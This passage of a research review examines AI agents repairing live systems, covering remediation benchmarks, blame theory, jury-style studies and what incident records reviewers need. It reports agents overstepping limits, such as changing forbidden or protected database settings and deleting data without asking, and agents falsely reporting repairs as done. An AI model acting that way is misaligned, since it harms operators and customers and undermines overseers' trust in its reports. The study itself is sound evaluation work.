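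In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 100 tasks from real freelance software jobs and instructed agents to question a simulated client before writing any code. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of the tasks with no client to ask, 49% with one, and 75% when it received the full requirements at the start. Neither *SWE-Clar* nor HiL-Bench involves live operations, so a company can't assume that the improvement carries over to restarts and deletions.

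The harness also affects how often a model asks questions. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of UnderSpecBench runs in its own harness and in 10.5% in OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suggest that its own harness makes asking easier, and they recommend choosing a harness that does. But the model overstepped in about a third of runs in both, because the extra questions mostly replaced dry runs and safe successes rather than harmful guesses. *Ask or Assume?* (2026) describes a multi-agent system for coding that asks little on simple tasks and more on complex ones.

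Training can improve an agent's judgement about when to ask. An agent trained with the method in *CLEAT* (2026) asked about 85.6% of vague instructions and correctly judged whether a question was needed in 84% of all cases, including those with complete instructions. The second figure matters because questions take up people's time. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models many agents that share one human, so each question one agent avoids leaves more of the human's attention for the others. An agent that asks about every branch could delay another agent's question about the production database.

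## Experiments in which agents repair running systems

A remediation agent can fail even when its instruction to restore the service is clear, because it has to find out what is wrong and choose a repair while customers keep sending requests. Researchers test this ability with live benchmarks, in which an agent works on a running application that they have deliberately broken.

### How a live benchmark works

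The researchers deploy an application and a program that sends it steady traffic. They then inject a fault, such as the wrong network port for one service, and start the agent, which can read metrics and logs and change the system. When the agent reports that it has finished, a program checks whether the service has recovered.

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) has 90 such problems. The agent submits a written diagnosis, then repairs the system. A language model grades the diagnosis by answering nine yes-or-no questions, and a human expert agreed with its verdict in 95 of 100 sampled cases. This table gives the percentage of runs that succeeded, with three runs per problem.

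| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Successful repair | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5 | 78.5 | 54.8 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6 | 75.6 | 60.7 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0 | 63.7 | 53.3 |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4 | 40.4 | 27.4 |

Stratus, an agent built for operations work, has the highest repair rate. With Sonnet, it repaired 83.3% of the problems from older benchmarks but only 59.0% of those with new kinds of failure, such as disk errors and metastable overloads. Its overall rate fell to 61.1% when Clark and colleagues added brief, unrelated disturbances like those a busy system constantly produces.

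Agents also repaired the system in 22–62% of the runs in which their diagnosis was wrong. Some matched a familiar symptom to a familiar fix, and others kept trying until the failure stopped. With Sonnet, Stratus averaged 3.8 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a correct one. Extra attempts do little harm in a benchmark, but on a production system each one could cause another outage.

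A repair rate also depends on what the final check tests. ITBench, an older benchmark, counts a problem as solved when its alert clears. Clark and colleagues point out that a program that only restarts services could pass 8 of ITBench's 18 repair problems without fixing the defects.

### The right service and the wrong remedy

Finding the faulty service is easier for current models than choosing a repair. Qi, Luan and colleagues (2026) measured the two steps separately in *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?*, using a benchmark called R2Act. It contains 302 recorded incidents from Online Boutique, a demonstration shop made up of small services. The model receives logs, metrics and other evidence, names the faulty service and the type of fault, and picks a repair from seven operations, such as restarting a service or raising its memory limit. It must also supply the details the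 operation needs. The repair plan counts as valid only if it matches one the researchers listed for that incident.

The five strongest models, which also received retrieved reference material, named the right service in 91.4–99.7% of incidents, but only 36.8–60.3% of their plans were valid. Even when a model correctly identified both the service and the type of fault, its plan was invalid 39.5–62.0% of the time.

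In one incident, a DNS fault stopped the shop's cart service from looking up the network addresses of services it depended on. The valid repair was to fix the lookup. Restarting the cart service would interrupt customers without fixing the fault. The five models named the right service in 88–100% of the DNS incidents but didn't produce a valid plan for any of them.

None of the five models produced a valid plan for any of the 96 DNS faults among the 302 incidents. These faults account for 480 of the models' 755 invalid plans, and about 73% of their plans for the other faults were valid. The zero scores may partly reflect strict marking. Qi and colleagues say the plans for DNS faults often left out the dependency whose address the service couldn't find, but an engineer might well accept a plan that said only "fix DNS for the cart service".

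But strict marking explains only part of the gap. Across all faults, 513 of the invalid plans used the wrong operation, while 224 used a plausible operation but were otherwise incomplete or unsuitable. Counting all 224 as valid would raise the average share of valid plans from 50% to 65%.

Qi and colleagues also ran one model's plans on a live system, and all 146 of its valid plans restored the service. But the test credited only plans that already matched the list, so it doesn't show whether some of the rejected plans would have worked too.

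Another weakness of R2Act is that it creates its faults with Chaos Mesh, a tool that deliberately disrupts systems. Clark and colleagues criticise other benchmarks for relying on such tools, because the system then contains no real defect and the only true repair is to stop the tool. The same criticism applies to R2Act, so it is better evidence of how models choose repairs than of whether those repairs would work.

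### Stopping at the wrong moment

A correct repair can also fail if the agent stops before the system recovers, or keeps changing things afterwards. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla et al., 2026) gave newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, up to an hour for each of 20 tasks. It ran 3,000 trials across ten combinations of model and harness, at several reasoning settings.

A trial succeeds only if it passes two gates. The outcome gate measures errors, response times and successful requests for three minutes after the agent has stopped, while traffic continues. The safety gate checks that the repair lasts by restarting the affected service or repeating the fault's trigger. It also checks that protected data is intact and that the agent changed only permitted settings. An agent that cleared a backlog by deleting the waiting messages would fail the safety gate, even though the queue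 looked healthy. The researchers confirmed that, for every task, a reference repair passes and doing nothing fails.

The best configuration, GPT-6 Astra at its second-highest reasoning setting, passed 64.3% of its trials according to the paper's abstract, but 60.0% according to the paper's detailed results. In 1,638 trials, the agent carried out every action in the reference repair, but only 966 of those trials (59%) passed.

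Of the 672 that failed, 340 failed only because the service had not recovered. Sometimes a queue was still draining or a restart was still in progress, but more often the agent had not cleaned up damage left by the fault, such as duplicate records. Another 329 failed a safety check. In 145 of these, the agent had moved a maintenance job to a time that was still unsafe, and in 38 it had set a connection pool correctly and then raised it above its safe limit.

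Fu and colleagues conclude that agents mainly struggle to know when to stop. They recorded what agents did after completing the full repair:

| After the full repair, the agent | Trials | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| made no further change | 638 | 69.6% |
| made further changes | 931 | 53.0% |
| declared success within 2 minutes | 441 | 71.7% |
| declared success after 2–10 minutes | 782 | 59.9% |
| declared success after 10 minutes or more | 143 | 18.6% |

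The agents that stopped soonest did best, even though many agents stopped too soon. A likely explanation is that agents stop when they see a healthy service and keep working when they see trouble, so a delay is often a symptom of a repair that is going badly. The pattern also held within 11 of the 12 tasks that had enough trials to compare. That rules out the possibility that slow agents just had harder tasks, but two trials of the same task can still go differently. The figures therefore don't show that an agent would do better by finishing earlier. They are consistent with the researchers' advice to test the service under load and then leave a working repair alone.

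One test may not be enough to confirm a repair. In a separate experiment, a hidden process put the fault back about once a second, so no repair could last. In 11 of 17 trials, the agent reported that it had fixed the problem. Each time, a test write had succeeded in the gap before the fault returned.

Agents can also stop investigating too soon. Twelve of the tasks had more than one fault. In 595 trials of these tasks, the agent completed only part of the repair, and in 549 of those it said the work was done. Only 15 of the 595 passed.

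Clark and colleagues found something similar in *SREGym*, where agents tended to treat the first plausible anomaly as the cause. In one problem, a service crashed because someone had changed its database password. The agents often blamed a low memory limit, although they had seen that the service could reach the database but not log in. In one run, the agent mentioned the password command several times but still concluded that memory was the cause.

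More reasoning helped little in *Incident-Arena*. Across eight models, the pass rate rose from 39.2% at the lowest reasoning setting to 43.8% at the highest, while the average cost of a trial more than doubled. The uncertainty range for that 4.6-point gain is −4.8 to +13.8 points, so the true effect could be zero. This makes sense if many of the failures come from not checking the system again, since an agent has to look at a queue to know whether it has drained.

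### Unsafe repairs and a comparison with people

In 448 of the failed *Incident-Arena* trials, the agent changed a setting that the task did not permit it to change. Of the 439 trials with a detailed record, 261 involved a setting in a different part of the system from the fault, and 70 involved a neighbouring setting in the right part. In another 57, the agent changed the correct setting by too much, and in 51 it altered protected database settings.

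The researchers kept the instructions short and hid the checks, so the agents may not have known which settings were off limits. Some of these failures could therefore have resulted from missing information. This explanation is weaker for the 261 changes elsewhere in the system, which were less likely to fix the fault.

Unsafe repairs are also common on databases. In *DBA-Bench*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested eight automated systems on 106 faults in PostgreSQL, a widely used database, while it handled live work. The systems achieved the required outcome in 19.6% of runs and did so safely in 12.4%, so more than a third of their successes broke a safety rule. The best system safely repaired 17.9% of the faults, compared with 93.4% for human database administrators.

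This gap is so large that it is probably real even if the test was somewhat unfair. Its exact size is less certain, because it depends on whether the people and the agents had the same tools, time and knowledge of the database. Expert administrators may also do better than whoever is on call in the middle of the night.

The gap may have narrowed since then. The specialised agents in *DBA-Bench* used GPT-5.5. In *Incident-Arena*, which tested later models, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 37% of trials and GPT-6 Astra passed 59%.

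### Many faults at once

Most benchmarks give the agent one incident at a time, starting from a clean system. An engineer on call may face several faults at once, with alerts that don't show which fault caused them. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) injected about 60 faults over an hour, with around six active at any moment. The agent ran every two minutes for up to 110 seconds and could keep notes between runs. Each fault lasted 4 to 12 minutes before the researchers removed it.

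Each fault earns credit in three stages. Let *a*, *b* and *c* equal 1 if the agent grouped the fault's alerts correctly, located its cause, and repaired it while it was active, and 0 otherwise. The credit for the fault is

(*a* + *ab* + *abc*) / 3

so locating a fault counts only if the agent also grouped its alerts, and a repair counts only after both. The score is the average credit on a scale from 0 to 100. An attempt at a forbidden operation, such as deleting the whole test environment, would halve it, but no agent made one.

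The best of ten methods scored 41.3. It used ordinary rules to group alerts and called a language model once per run to diagnose faults and plan repairs. The next-best method scored 33.5 without a language model, using a fixed table that matched each type of alert to an action. The fixed table also repaired the most faults, but only 2.4% of them.

As in R2Act, agents often found the right service and applied the wrong remedy. With Kimi K2.5, one agent took 46 actions, 44 of them aimed at faults it never repaired. In another case, a deployment specified the wrong software image, so the right repair was to return to the previous version. Claude Code identified the service but first tried two useless configuration changes and a patch that the benchmark rejected. It reached the correct repair two minutes before the researchers removed the fault, too late for the repair to take effect.

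#### How much the low scores mean

Several features of the experiment lower the repair rate. Tian and colleagues used two inexpensive models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, to keep costs below $8 a run. Some repairs require the agent to build and deploy new software, which is hard to finish before the fault disappears.

In shorter tests, one agent repaired 50% of faults when there were five and 18.3% when there were ten, compared with 0.6% in the full runs. Faults in the shorter tests also stayed in place until the end, so the agent had fewer faults to repair and more time to repair them. Kimi K2.5 repaired about 40% of the problems in *SREGym*, where it ran in a different agent and had half an hour for each problem.

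The scores also depend on chance. Each method faced the same schedule of faults once per application. When the researchers gave one agent three different schedules on the same application, it scored 7.3, 17.0 and 20.1, so small differences between methods mean little. The score of 41.3 came from cheap models, so it isn't a good estimate of what the best current models could do.

#### Did the agents make service worse?

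Tian and colleagues also estimated how many customer requests failed or were slow, as a percentage of the number in a run where no agent acted. The results ranged from 77.4% to 150.5%. For 7 of the 19 combinations of method and model, the result was above 100%, which means customers were worse off than they would have been without an agent.

The evidence that some agents made the outages worse is weak. One agent's result was 124.3%, but it took only five actions in three full runs. Another agent never acted, yet its results were 92.8% with one model and 98.6% with the other. The measure evidently varies by several points for reasons unrelated to the agent's actions, and the researchers had only one recording without an agent to compare each result with.

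The method at 150.5% took 68 actions, nearly half of them aimed at services with no active fault, which makes real harm more plausible in its case. But the top-scoring method, using the same model, took 69 actions, misdirected almost the same share, and scored 92.1%. Repeated runs with and without each agent would show whether either difference is real.

### Missing information or poor decisions?

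Most failures in these benchmarks look like poor decisions. The agents that restarted services with DNS faults usually knew which service was affected and what kind of fault it had. Those that left a queue draining could have measured the queue again.

In R2Act, extra evidence helped some models and not others. With logs alone, 32.1% of the model Qwen's plans were valid, and this rose to 48.0% when it also had system events and metrics. The share for another model, GLM, stayed near 62%. GLM seems to have lacked knowledge about repairs. Without retrieved reference material, it still named the right service in 99.7% of incidents, but only 31.5% of its plans were valid, about half the share with the material. A company could supply some of that knowledge by writing down which repair suits which fault.

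Some failures are harder to classify because the agent could have found the missing fact, but nothing drew attention to it. Each metastable problem in *SREGym* combines a bad application setting, such as too many retries, with a limit on processor time or memory that keeps the overload going. The limit produces no error message, and the agent can find it only by reading the configuration. Agents often found the bad setting, but none identified how it interacted with the limit. In one run, the agent blamed a network delay that didn't exist and proposed removing it. A reviewer could attribute such a failure to incomplete context or to a careless investigation, as with the 87% reading in Patil's example.

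Missing information mattered more in *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026), which follows Claude Code's work on real database faults in a live messaging system at a large technology company. Five of the faults depended on how concurrent operations interfered with each other, and in all five the agent lacked access to information it needed. Its wrong guesses were reasonable given what it could see, but it learned that each was wrong only after the team had deployed another change.

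Five incidents at one company can't show how common this is, but benchmarks would miss it because their designers want every task to be solvable, and so usually give the agent access to the evidence it needs. In production, nobody has checked beforehand that the agent can see the cause of the next fault. The benchmarks therefore show that agents often make poor repairs even with good access, and they probably understate how often an agent in production has to guess.

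## Theories of cause and blame applied to an outage

The teams in Patil's account disagreed about whether the agent or the infrastructure had failed. They could have agreed on every event in the timeline and still disagreed, because "whose fault was it?" combines the questions of what caused the outage, who must answer for it, and what the company should change.

Suppose an agent restarts part of the ticket shop's ordering service during a busy hour, and clients retry failed orders without limit until the service collapses. The restart, the load and the retries all contributed to the outage. The manager who let the agent act without approval may be the one accountable for it. The best fix may be to cap retries, even though the engineer who wrote the retry code followed normal practice and has since left the company.

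According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, people often confuse responsibility with liability, which concerns who must pay for harm. Some philosophers, including Helen Nissenbaum, focus instead on who has to explain what happened. This approach suits many outages, where nobody sues but customers still want an explanation.

### When every factor was necessary

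Under the but-for test, a factor is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. All three factors at the ticket shop pass, because the service would have coped without the restart, at low load, or with a tight cap on retries. An infrastructure engineer can therefore truthfully say that there would have been no outage without the agent, and the agent's developer can say the same about the retries.

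Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, reviews a more formal definition of causation that Halpern developed with the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It starts from a model, which is a list of variables and equations that describe how they affect one another. Let *R*, *H* and *T* equal 1 if there was a restart, high load and unlimited retries, and 0 otherwise. The outage *O* is then

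*O* = min(*R*, *H*, *T*)

so it happens only if all three equal 1. Halpern's own example is a forest fire in wood so wet that it takes both lightning and a dropped match to start it. Roughly, a factor is an actual cause if changing it would have changed the outcome, either in the situation as it was or in a suitable variation of it. The restart, the load and the retries all qualify without any variation.

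What counts as a cause depends on the model. Halpern points out that a model with no variable for smoking can't identify smoking as the cause of a patient's lung cancer. Likewise, a review that lists only the agent's commands can't identify the retry policy as the cause of the outage. The person who builds the model also decides what to take for granted, such as oxygen in the forest-fire model. An infrastructure team may take retries for granted because they have been there for years, while the agent's developers may take restarts for granted because operators have always done them. Halpern considers this dependence on the model an advantage, because it moves the argument to which model describes the world better. That argument is more useful, but the definition won't tell the teams which model to choose.

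Overloads also need a more detailed model than a forest fire does. Halpern's version excludes loops in which two variables affect each other, and an overload contains one, since failures cause retries, which cause more failures. A reviewer can avoid the loop by using separate variables for the load at 3:47, the retries at 3:48 and so on, but that takes a precise timeline.

Actual causation is all or nothing. To compare causes, Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define a degree of responsibility of

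1 / (*k* + 1)

where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the factor alone. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters have to switch sides before any one vote matters, so each voter has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each winning vote already matters and scores 1. At the ticket shop, *k* is 0 for the restart, the load and the retries. All three score 1, so the measure doesn't rank them.

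The tie still helps the shop decide what to change. A score of 1 means that removing that factor alone would have prevented the outage, so the shop can pick whichever factor is easiest to remove. It can cap retries, for example, but it can't prevent busy hours.

### When either factor would have been enough

Suppose two agents restart different instances at the same moment, and either restart would have brought the service down by itself. On its own, the but-for test implies that neither restart caused the outage, because the other would have been enough. Halpern and Pearl's definition avoids this by testing each restart in a variation where the other agent did nothing. This variation requires one change, so each restart is a cause with a degree of responsibility of 1/2.

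The order of events can change which agent counts as a cause. In an example from Chockler and Halpern, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and shatters it. If the model records whose rock hit the bottle, only Suzy's throw is a cause, although Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. Likewise, if the first restart had already brought the service down when the second began, only the first agent caused the outage.

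*Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) reports that the measure roughly matches how people divide responsibility. But a score of 1/2 doesn't mean that a party owes half the damages. Chockler and Halpern cite a standard principle of American law that a defendant's responsibility doesn't shrink because someone else also caused the harm. Without it, a company could halve its responsibility by running a second careless agent.

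Another limitation of *k*, according to *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021), is that it depends only on the smallest group of changes involving a factor and ignores how many such groups the factor belongs to. The paper instead uses the Shapley value, a standard way of dividing a result among the members of a group. If engineers fix the factors one at a time, a factor's Shapley value is the share of all possible orders in which fixing it is the step that prevents the outage.

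| What was enough to cause the outage | Factors that pass the but-for test | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart, high load and retries together | All three | 1 each | 1/3 each |
| Either of two restarts | Neither | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
| A faulty configuration alone, or a restart and retries together | None | 1/2 each | Configuration 2/3, restart 1/6, retries 1/6 |

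In the last row, engineers have to fix the configuration and either the restart or the retries. The Shapley value reflects this, but the degree of responsibility doesn't. Neither measure distinguishes between the three factors in the first row, because their roles in the model are identical. Anyone who wants to single out the agent there needs a reason other than causation.

### What the agent ought to have known

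Blame depends partly on what the actor knew. The degree of responsibility is calculated as if the facts were known, but an agent that restarts a service without checking the load doesn't know them. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a degree of blame, which averages the actor's responsibility over the situations the actor thought possible beforehand, weighted by their probabilities. In their example, a firing squad has ten marksmen. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

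If the agent knew about the retries and gave high load a probability of 0.05, its degree of blame is

0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0 = 0.05

The agent's restart was fully responsible for the outage, but the agent is hardly to blame. This is what people mean when they call an action sound given the context the agent had.

Awkwardly, though, an agent that never considered high load has a degree of blame of 0, so blame falls as the agent considers less. Chockler and Halpern discuss a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing that it can kill people with high blood pressure. Given what the doctor believed, the degree of blame is 0. A lawyer could argue that the danger was well documented and that the doctor should have tested the patient's blood pressure. By that standard, the degree of blame is high. The calculation works with either what the doctor believed or what the doctor should have known, and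 the lawyer has to persuade the court which one to use.

The agent's blame varies in the same way. It is 0.05 given the agent's own estimate. If the agent should have realised that services slow down more often when they are busy, its estimate should have been higher, and its blame is about 0.17. If it should have queried the monitor, it would have known that the load was high, and its blame is 1. The measure doesn't determine which of these figures is right. Checking would have taken little effort compared with the harm of a bad restart, so there is a good case for 1. That case would be much weaker if the missing fact were a promise that only a salesperson remembered.

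Reviewers may also struggle to decide what probabilities to attribute to a language model. If load never appears in the model's trace, a reviewer can't tell whether to treat the omission as a low estimate or as no estimate. Chockler and Halpern add that they deliberately left intentions and alternative actions out of their measures, though both matter for moral blame.

### Judging a restart after it has failed

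After the outage, everyone knows that the load was high, and given that knowledge the agent's degree of blame is 1. A reviewer who unintentionally uses that knowledge to judge the decision is showing outcome bias, the tendency to think worse of a decision because it turned out badly.

The psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated outcome bias in 1988. In one case, students read about a doctor who went ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. Some read that the operation succeeded and others that the patient died. All of them had the same information as the doctor, but they rated the doctor's thinking as better when the patient survived. Students who were asked felt that the outcome shouldn't affect their ratings. The experiments covered medical decisions and gambles, so they don't show how strong the bias would be in an incident review.

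Incident reviews encourage people to judge a decision by its outcome, because companies hold most reviews after something has gone wrong. If an agent restarts a service blindly 20 times and one restart causes an outage, the review will examine that one, even though the other 19 decisions were no better.

The outcome can still be legitimate evidence about the agent's decision. The students in Baron and Hershey's study knew everything the doctor knew, but a reviewer often has to work out what was in the agent's context. In that case, an outage is a reason to suspect that the agent missed something, though the reviewer still has to find out what.

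### Four places to put the blame

People who want to blame the agent can point out that it chose the action and, in most of the known cases, could have checked first. An engineer who restarted a busy service without looking at the load would have to explain why. But Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) note in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, an analysis for the Australian government, that nobody can sanction an AI or hold it answerable. It is also unclear what to blame. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asks whether every version of a machine would be held responsible for what a single example did. Blaming the agent makes most sense as an answer to the third question, when a change to its prompt, tools or training would make it check.

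It is natural to blame the infrastructure, because a service that collapses after one routine restart would probably have collapsed eventually, perhaps after a hardware fault. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), which reviews 164 scholarly works and 100 practitioner records, among other sources, finds that many apparent model failures begin elsewhere in the system. In one database incident it discusses, the same failure could reach both the live data and the data needed for recovery, and a warning in the agent's prompt did nothing to separate them.

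One objection to blaming the infrastructure is that it may have worked well for years because the people who ran it checked the load before restarting anything. A company that replaces them with an agent that doesn't check has removed a safeguard, even if no server has changed. Companies also run vulnerable systems deliberately, to save money. Nearly every large system has some such weakness, so a reviewer could blame the infrastructure for almost any outage, which makes that verdict less informative.

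If the agent relied on an outdated dependency graph, the inputs seem to be the cause, since a more capable model or a new employee would have made the same mistake. The outdated wiki page at Amazon is an example. However, someone decided that the agent could act on the graph without checking its age. Tracing a bad input to its source also has no obvious end. The graph may be wrong because a team split a service without updating the graph, and the team may not have updated it because nobody told them an agent used it. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* observes that people tend to shift blame upstream, away from their own part in a failure.

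The remaining candidate for blame is the operator, the organisation that runs the agent. It grants the permissions, decides which actions need approval, and can explain the outage, compensate those affected and make changes. The degree of blame also supports blaming the operator. The agent decides about one restart, with a 5% chance of high load, so its degree of blame is 0.05. If the operator lets it make 50 such restarts a year, and the loads are independent, there is a 92% chance that at least one will happen at high load. By the same formula, an operator that knew this and knew about the retries has a degree of blame of 0.92 for leaving the retries unlimited.

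Under American law, an employer can be liable for an employee's entire share of the fault. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that applying the same rule to agents would stop companies from using an agent's "autonomy" as an excuse, just as they generally can't use a human employee's.

By default, the operator is the best of the four to hold accountable for an outage. The case for this is weaker when a vendor concealed a defect, because the operator couldn't have known the risk. Naming the operator also doesn't identify anyone in particular, so the dispute may move inside the organisation.

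### Many hands and the nearest human

At the ticket shop, one engineer wrote the retry code, another chose the size of the connection pool, a vendor built the agent, and a manager let it act alone. Each decision was defensible. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. As AIhub summarises it, responsibility spreads across so many people that no individual seems accountable.

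Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing in the 1990s, as one of four barriers to accountability. The others were the belief that bugs are inevitable, the habit of blaming the computer, and software companies' practice of owning their products while disclaiming liability for them. All four could appear in a dispute over an agent. Someone who says "the model hallucinated", for example, is both treating the error as inevitable and blaming the computer.

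Using agents increases the number of people and components that can contribute to an outage. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) lists the system prompt, the user's prompt, the model's own output, its tools and other agents among the things that shape what an agent does. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) leaves open whether the agent's owner, the user who triggered the action or the organisation that deployed the agent should be responsible.

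Some philosophers conclude that nobody is responsible. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that manufacturers don't control learning machines well enough to be responsible for everything they do, so society has to either ban the machines or accept a "responsibility gap". This seems too pessimistic for the restart example, because the operator could have predicted that one of the 50 would go wrong, even though it couldn't have predicted that particular restart.

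Reid and colleagues give three reasons why a reviewer may fail to find the agent that caused an outcome. The record may be incomplete, it may be complete but too hard to interpret, or the harm may have come from the interaction of many individually reasonable actions, so that no step was decisive. They call the third case diffuse causation. They think better records can solve the first two problems, but that in the third a reviewer can only attribute the outcome to all the participating agents together.

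The idea of diffuse causation mixes cause with fault. Vaccaro's three agents, which adjusted the same database for different reasons until it failed, would be an example of diffuse causation. Stopping any one of them might have saved the database, in which case several steps were decisive, but the reviewer can't find a step that anyone should have recognised as wrong.

Regardless of that distinction, Reid and colleagues advise organisations to assign accountability in advance, for instance to a system's owner or whoever approves its actions. Someone then has to answer for an outage even if its causes remain in dispute. This works only if the organisation can trace each agent to a named person, which is difficult when several people or agents share credentials.

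The wrong person can also be held accountable. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for the way blame falls on the human closest to an automated system when it fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology and the company behind it. The engineer who wakes at 3:47 and approves a restart is in this position, because their name is on the approval even though they saw only the agent's summary. Amazon's "user error" explanation of the Kiro outage may be another case, but too little is public about what the engineer knew to be sure.

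According to the AIhub article, people in this position also do much of the work that keeps automated systems reliable, but the technology gets the credit. If an engineer rejects ten bad restarts that an agent proposes in a month, the agent's record improves, but the engineer still takes the blame for approving an eleventh.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it makes no sense to blame someone who couldn't have avoided an accident by acting differently. Jarmak similarly advises assigning responsibility only where control exists. This principle doesn't excuse a developer who turns off an agent's permission prompts, as Grigorev did, because that developer had control and gave it up.

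### How people divide blame between humans and machines

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, tested how people judge cause and blame in five experiments with British and American participants. In the basic story, a user asks an AI system to make money, and the system decides to do it by hacking bank accounts. Participants rated how much the user and the AI were to blame on separate scales from 0 to 100. Other versions changed who chose the method or swapped the roles of the user and the AI.

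| Version of the story | Person's average blame | AI's average blame |
|---|---|---|
| Person orders the hacking, AI carries it out | 87 | 47 |
| Person asks for money, AI decides to hack | 50 | 74 |
| AI orders the hacking, person carries it out | 87 | 57 |
| AI asks for money, person decides to hack | 94 | 26 |

When one side only asked for money, participants put more blame on the side that decided to hack. When one side ordered the hacking, participants blamed the person more, whether the person gave the order or carried it out. The AI's blame rating dropped to 47 when it followed an order, while a person who followed the AI's order still got 87.

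The story's description of the system also affected blame. When the researchers split the AI into a language model and a tool that carried out its plans, the user's average blame in the second version fell from 50 to 28, even though the user had done nothing different and the ratings didn't have to add up to a fixed total. Adding a developer who had skipped security tests also lowered the user's ratings but had little effect on the AI's. Readers of an incident report might therefore blame the engineer less if it lists the model, the harness and the vendor separately than if it refers only to "the agent".

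Restarting a slow service is normal and, unlike hacking a bank, not obviously wrong. Participants often explained their ratings by citing intent, foreseeability or broken norms, so an agent whose action looked sensible might get less blame. Other results also vary with the situation. Nguyen and colleagues, summarizing earlier research, cite one experiment in which people blamed an automated driver less than a human one when both had made mistakes, and another in which they blamed automated drivers more.

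Nguyen and colleagues' own experiment includes a case much closer to an outage. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two of four stories. In one story, the owners of an electronics store and a restaurant share a web server. The store owner manages it but has ignored two emails recommending backups and clear labels. The restaurant owner asks an AI system to fix a slow website without mentioning the store's data. The system finds the disk full, assumes that orders more than a week old no longer matter, and deletes them without asking. Most of the deleted orders belong to the store, which loses $100,000.

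Thirty-six percent of participants assigned some fault to the AI system itself in at least one of the four stories. One who gave it 65% of the fault in the data-loss story wrote that "it deleted important business data without checking with anyone first." The researchers then told participants that an AI isn't a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the victim, the user and the company that had built and deployed the system.

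In 73% of the cases where a participant had blamed the AI, removing the AI did not shift its full share of the blame to the company. One participant had assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. Without the AI, the victim's share rose to 25% and the user's to 45%, while the company's fell to 30%.

The 73% figure rests on the assumption that the AI's share belongs to the company. If participants had scaled up the other three shares in proportion, some of the AI's share would have gone to the victim and the user anyway. They received more than that in only 27% of cases. Even this figure may include some random variation, because no comparison group answered twice with the AI still on the list. In the data-loss story, the store owner ended up with an average of 41% of the fault, though the researchers had written the story so that the owner would be about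 half at fault.

The last stage tested whether rules about who pays affect judgments of who was at fault. Some participants learned of a rule under which a small change in the percentages of fault could decide whether the victim received any compensation, or whether one defendant could owe all of it. Findings that favoured the victim were 3.9 percentage points more common with these rules than without them, but none of the four rules had a clear effect on its own. Only 10 of 258 verdicts crossed a threshold. Participants who explained such a change mostly gave a new argument about the facts and didn't mention the money. One participant raised the company's share from 10% to 51%, the threshold at which it could owe all the compensation, and justified this by citing an assurance about data safety that wasn't in the story.

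## Finding the decisive error: records and attribution experiments

An agent's share of the blame for an outage depends on what it knew or could have found out when it acted. A reviewer needs records made at the time to establish this. Even with complete records, it can be hard to find the step that went wrong, and since 2025 researchers have been testing how well people and language models can find it.

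### The records a reviewer needs

Suppose an agent restarts one of the ticket shop's ordering instances at 3:47 and the service collapses. The reviewer first has to establish that an agent issued the restart. Coding agents often work with their developer's credentials, so the cloud provider's log records their commands under the developer's name. For example, Claude Code was using Alexey Grigorev's access when it deleted the DataTalks.Club platform. A log of the deletions alone would look the same if he had typed the commands himself.

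The reviewer also needs the exact text the model received before it chose the restart, with the age of every reading in it. Suppose 87 of the 100 shared connections were in use. If the text contains that figure, the agent had the crucial fact and restarted the service anyway. If it contains an hour-old figure of 40, the agent acted on outdated information. If it contains no figure, the reviewer has to find out whether the agent could have queried one. The restart command is identical in all three cases, so the reviewer can't distinguish them from a log of commands.

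Investigators also need to know which model made the choice and with which settings, and the model's name may not be enough. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs that intermittently made Claude's answers worse between August and early September 2025. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of hardware, which Willison (2025) says adds complexity. Two requests to the same model can therefore run on different hardware, and the customer's own records wouldn't show it.

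Finally, the reviewer needs the state of the live system at 3:47. An agent's trace contains only what the agent looked up or received. If the agent never checked the connection pool, the reviewer has to get the 87% figure from the company's monitoring system. By the time of the review, that system may have replaced its detailed readings with hourly averages.

Tracing standards cover part of this list. OpenTelemetry, a widely used open standard for recording what software does, has conventions for agents, with fields for the agent's name, the model and each tool call. In 2025 the project still classed these conventions as under development, and recording the text of prompts and answers was optional. Companies can have good reason to omit that text, since prompts may contain customers' data. Anthropic, quoted by Willison, says its own privacy practices made it harder to investigate the reports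 of bad answers.

### Asking the agent for its reasons

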